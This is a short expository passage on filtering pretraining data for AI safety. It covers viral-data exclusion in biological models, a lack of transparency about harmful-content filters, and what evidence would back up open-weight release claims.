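Developers already filter pretraining data for several purposes. Maiwald and colleagues cite the language models Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out viral data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content had explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

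Pretraining filtering that is described as safety work does not always target dangerous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists such filtering as part of the model's safety work, but the filters it describes remove duplicates, sexual content and personal information. Filters designed for individual harms are still only planned.

Some developers have cited filtering as a reason they could safely release a model's weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the protein study. To support that argument, a developer would need to show what the model can do after an attacker has retrained it on the filtered-out material and given it a search tool.
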